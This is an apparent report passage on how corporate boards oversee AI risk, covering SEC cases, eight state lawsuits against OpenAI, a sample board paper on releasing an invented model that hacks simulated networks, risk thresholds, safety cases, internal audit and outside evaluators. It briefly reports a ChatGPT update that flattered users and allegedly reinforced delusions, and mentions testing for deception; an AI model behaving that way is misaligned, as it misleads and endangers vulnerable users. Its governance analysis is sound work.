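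The SEC has been more willing to punish companies for exaggerated claims about AI than for overseeing it badly. In March 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders, had misled investors about how much human help the system needed. These cases give directors much more reason to ask whether a product does what the company claims than to ask who it might harm.

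### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a state court. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and keep using it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits are also about AI agents that hack.

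The states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and didn't adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account nor *Eight States Sue OpenAI* mentions a claim that the directors learned of those risks. The states probably don't need to make that claim, because a consumer protection case generally depends on what a company told its customers. A warning that went no higher than a product manager could matter as much as one that reached the board. But shareholders suing directors in Delaware have to show what the directors themselves knew.

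In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because its formal test results looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. A board that saw only those results would have had no reason to worry. User approval is also a poor measure of safety when the fault is that the product tells people what they want to hear.

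OpenAI responded to the suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections," including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system could be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Its response is a reasonable defence of the current product, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI failed to disclose risks it knew about earlier. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

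The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, which goes well beyond an ordinary consumer case. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Settlements that large could make harm to users a serious financial risk, even for directors focused only on shareholders.

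The states may be able to demand internal documents showing whether anyone told OpenAI's directors about distressed users. A rise in users with delusions would not cross any of OpenAI's published thresholds. The Safety and Security Committee could still ask about such harm, but it is unclear whether its authority covers what a chatbot says to vulnerable users, such as lonely teenagers.

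## What should an AI risk report to a board contain?

A board paper on an AI risk should state the decision the directors need to make and give them the information to make it. Failures at other organisations suggest most of what it should include.

| What the paper needs | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A decision, with options and their costs | Nobody asked Marriott's directors whether to shut down the reservation system |
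| Evidence, with its uncertainty | NASA's managers saw an optimistic conclusion about foam 640 times as large as anything NASA had tested |
| Thresholds and actions agreed in advance | OpenAI had no safeguard standard for Critical models when Astra neared that level |
| Dissenting views | OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT although some expert testers thought it seemed off |
| A route around the executive whose project is at stake | A chief information officer who controlled the slides let a board believe late security work was on schedule |
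| A check that someone took the agreed action | Capital One's board didn't hold managers accountable for fixing weaknesses |

Nobody seems to have tested whether papers like this reduce risk, so the case for them rests on these failures.

### One line, rewritten

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is about to release a model called Wren. The board's quarterly risk report has one line about it: "Cyber capability risk: amber, mitigations on track." A director can't tell what Wren can do, what the mitigations are, or whether the board needs to decide anything. Here is how a single page could present the same finding, with invented numbers.

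#### For decision on 16 February: how should Larkfield release Wren?

**Recommendation.** Release Wren on 2 March to 400 vetted customers only (option B). If the committee makes no decision, Wren stays unreleased.

**Finding.** Working alone, Wren broke into 9 of 30 simulated company networks. Last June the board agreed that if a model broke into 6 or more, Larkfield would release it to the public only once its safeguards blocked 95% of misuse attempts. The safeguards have blocked 174 of the red team's 200 attempts (87%).

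**Uncertainty.** Wren was tested on only 30 networks, so its true success rate could be from about 15% to 50%. The test may overstate the danger because the simulated networks had no human defenders, or understate it because criminals may have better tools than the testers.

| Option | Cost to Larkfield | Chance of an attack causing $10 billion in harm within a year |
|---|---|---|
| A. Release to everyone on 2 March | None at first, but it breaks the June rule | 3% (estimates from 1% to 8%) |
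| B. Release to vetted customers now, and to everyone once safeguards block 95% | $86 million | 0.6% (0.2% to 2%) |
| C. Release to nobody until safeguards block 95% | $126 million | 0.5% (0.1% to 2%) |

Six staff and two outside experts made the risk estimates, and the table gives the median and range. The board's limit is 1%.

**Disagreement.** The head of the red team, who wrote option C, expects criminals to steal a vetted customer's login. The head of product prefers option A because a rival's public model is nearly as capable.

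The committee will meet within 48 hours to reconsider its decision if anyone uses Wren in a real attack, if Wren breaks into 15 of the 30 networks in a retest, or if the safeguards still block less than 95% on 11 May. The head of security can cut off access without waiting for the meeting.

**Check.** On 20 April, internal audit will report who has access to Wren and how the safeguards performed in the latest test.

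### Who bears the harm, and who writes the options

The last column of the table includes harm to people outside Larkfield, and counting that harm changes which option is better. Choosing B over A costs $86 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion attack by 2.4 percentage points, which prevents $240 million in expected harm. But if Larkfield would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is $24 million, so option A would look better in a paper that counted only the company's losses.

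Moving from B to C costs another $40 million and prevents about $10 million in expected harm. But these figures are guesses, and the ranges for B and C overlap almost completely, so the committee would in effect be deciding whether to believe the head of the red team about stolen logins.

Whoever chooses the options can steer the decision, for instance by placing the one they favour between a reckless option and a ruinous one. This is harder to do if the strongest critic writes one of the options. Putting the disagreement in writing also lets directors learn of it without a confrontation in the meeting. One director told Proudfoot and colleagues, "Don't show up the CEO," and a junior employee has more reason than a director to follow that advice.

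### Thresholds that executives can't easily move

Larkfield's June rule pairs two measurements, as Campos and colleagues recommend. A *key risk indicator* measures the danger, here the number of networks Wren can break into. A *key control indicator* measures the protection, here the share of misuse attempts that the safeguards block. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the company holds back until the control indicator reaches its own.

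Both thresholds depend on the risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept. Larkfield's is a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack. A board that wants to accept less risk has to demand better safeguards or act when models are less capable. Directors can help set the tolerance without technical training, because engineers have no special authority on how much harm is acceptable.

A company's board doesn't either, when most of the harm would fall on other people. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the risk tolerance, as US aviation regulators do by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They want developers to choose a similar figure openly and justify it until AI regulators set one.

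Developers have tried only parts of this approach. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks. None showed that meeting its safeguard targets would keep risk below a stated limit, and every company scored under 25% for defining its limits.

Astra was a real test of an agreed threshold. The threshold worked as an alarm, but OpenAI hadn't decided in advance which safeguards a Critical model needed, so executives had to work out the response during the emergency.

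Companies can also set a threshold so high that no model reaches it, or change a threshold once a model reaches it. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had made some of their commitments weaker or less specific during the study, without clearly justifying the changes.

When a result is close to a threshold, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed, even if the threshold stays fixed. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section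 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Directors who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would not have known how close the result was. They need the estimate, its range, and a rule for what happens when the range includes the threshold. Larkfield's rule uses the measured score, so nobody can avoid it by arguing that Wren's true success rate might be 15%.

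The board can best protect a threshold from gaming by approving every change to it and allowing none while a model is under review. An outside tester can also keep some test problems secret so that staff can't train the model on them. These measures make a threshold harder to evade, but they can't show that 6 networks out of 30 was the right number. If a threshold is too low, a committee that keeps granting exceptions may stop taking them seriously, as NASA seems to have done with its thousands of waivers. A committee also needs the power to stop a model that passes every test, as OpenAI's committee can.

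### The argument behind the page

Directors should be able to consult a longer document in which the staff explain why they think an option is safe enough. This can be a safety case, in which they start with a claim, such as "releasing Wren to vetted customers keeps the risk under 1%," break it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each.

Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments that a model won't cause a particular harm: it can't, its safeguards would prevent it, or it is unlikely to try. Tests show that Wren can break into networks, which rules out the first argument. The third doesn't address the risk of criminals instructing Wren to attack. The case for a public release therefore depends on the safeguards, which block too few attempts. A director can follow this reasoning without understanding how the tests work, and can then ask which step is weakest and who has tried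 to disprove it.

OpenAI has begun using safety cases, but in September it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. There is no public example yet of a safety case changing a board's decision about a model.

A safety case can also merely justify what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who wrote its safety case had missed the danger. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway." A board should therefore ask someone who gains nothing from a launch to write the best case against it.

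### What lawyers do to a frank paper

Larkfield's lawyers might well object to the page about Wren. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the victims could use the page to show that the directors knew the safeguards had failed in 13% of tests. Lawyers may soften the wording, or have staff send the finding to them first in the hope that legal privilege will keep it out of court.

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it doesn't protect the underlying facts, so Wren's test score wouldn't become privileged just because someone emailed it to the general counsel. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but not ones it would have prepared in similar form anyway.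 A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its 2019 breach for that reason.

Trying to keep a finding legally privileged can make it less useful. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which drew on more than 60 interviews, found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, restricted who in the company could see the results, and sometimes discouraged written reports. A board relying on such an investigation might never learn what to fix.

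The best reply to the lawyers is that a frank record can help directors who act on it. Delaware judges dismissed the suit against Marriott's directors and the 2026 suit against Boeing's directors over the door plug, partly because board papers showed that the directors were told about problems and management's response. The earlier suit against Boeing's directors, over two fatal crashes, went ahead and ended in a settlement. Larkfield could also put the facts and options in an ordinary board paper and the legal advice in a separate, privileged memo, which would give lawyers less reason to edit the test results.

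However, this protects directors better than it protects the company. A state that accused Larkfield of misleading customers about safety could still use the page as evidence. The page would also hurt directors who chose option A, by showing that they knowingly broke the company's own rule. The people who write board papers may feel safer writing "amber, mitigations on track," so boards will probably have to insist on frank papers.

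### Routes that don't pass through the project's boss

The head of product shouldn't write the paper on Wren or control who presents it. A chief risk officer could write it and speak to the committee without other executives in the room. Anonymous staff channels are a useful backup, but they work only if someone is worried enough to use them.

Internal audit can give directors a regular independent check. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that auditors who report directly to the board could give it a more accurate picture of the company's risks. It also warns that audits slow work down, that executives can gain influence over the auditors, and that the auditors may be unable to recognise bad practice. Capital One's internal auditors missed many of the company's weaknesses.

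*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Model audits provide the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date the fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and their results last longer. For example, an auditor could pick three findings each quarter and compare the tester's original notes with what the board read. This would show directors what they weren't told and require little knowledge of AI.

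Developers have hardly tried internal audit for AI risk. Microsoft scored highest in the study by Stelling and colleagues, at 50%, but it was unclear whether its auditors assessed AI risks or only checked that staff followed procedures. A yearly audit could also arrive three releases late, since Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days.

Developers have made more progress with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Earlier reviews were more limited. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, they saw only the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

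The next review had much better access, but the public saw much less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could at least disclose the redactions. On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give the full report to a committee of British MPs. The head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business accepted in a letter to the committee that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

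A company has much less reason to hide such evidence from its own directors. OpenAI has agreed to a six-week pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine its tests for problems such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise concerns about the terms of the work directly with the committee. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the directors should learn things that the public won't. The pilot was due to start in early December 2026 and has no results yet.

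Transluce's independence is limited because OpenAI approves its staff and decides whether to grant it more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme, which also includes METR and two other organisations, but argued that it fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

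### Friends and former colleagues

Outside evaluators and expert directors often know the people they are supposed to check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

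OpenAI's safety committee could have a similar problem. Paul Christiano once led a safety team at OpenAI, and METR grew out of an organisation Christiano founded. These ties don't show that anyone has been lenient with a friend, but a director may find it hard to doubt a former colleague's judgement, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous and the colleague has spent months on it.

In METR's defence, its evaluators publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. But that disagreement was fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, since both thought the overall risk was low. Disagreeing would be harder for evaluators if their finding threatened to stop a profitable launch. The field is so small that a ban on personal ties would exclude many of the people who understand the evidence. A committee can instead reduce deference by having its expert write down a view before hearing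 management's recommendation, and by asking a director without such ties to lead the questioning.

### The next meeting

The committee should begin its next meeting by following up on its last decision. Campos and colleagues suggest a register that lists each risk's owner, its current indicators, and a plan with deadlines. Someone other than the owner should check whether the work is done. At Larkfield, an internal auditor would compare the accounts that can use Wren with the 400 that the company approved. A finding that nobody approved 12 of the 412 accounts would be much more useful to the committee than a note that the action is complete.

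Directors could approve a one-page paper as automatically as they accept an amber rating, and Proudfoot and colleagues warn that long compliance checklists encourage box-ticking. Larkfield could make this less likely by replacing the old dashboard with the new page and moving risks that need no decision to an appendix. It could also count how often the committee rejects a recommendation, adds a condition or asks for more evidence. But a count of zero might mean only that the executives make good recommendations, and directors who know about the count may add pointless conditions to appear diligent.

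A drill would reveal more. Someone could give the committee a realistic paper about an invented model, with a serious flaw in the evidence, and see whether any director asks about the flaw. NVIDIA's safety framework already commits the company to regular safety drills.
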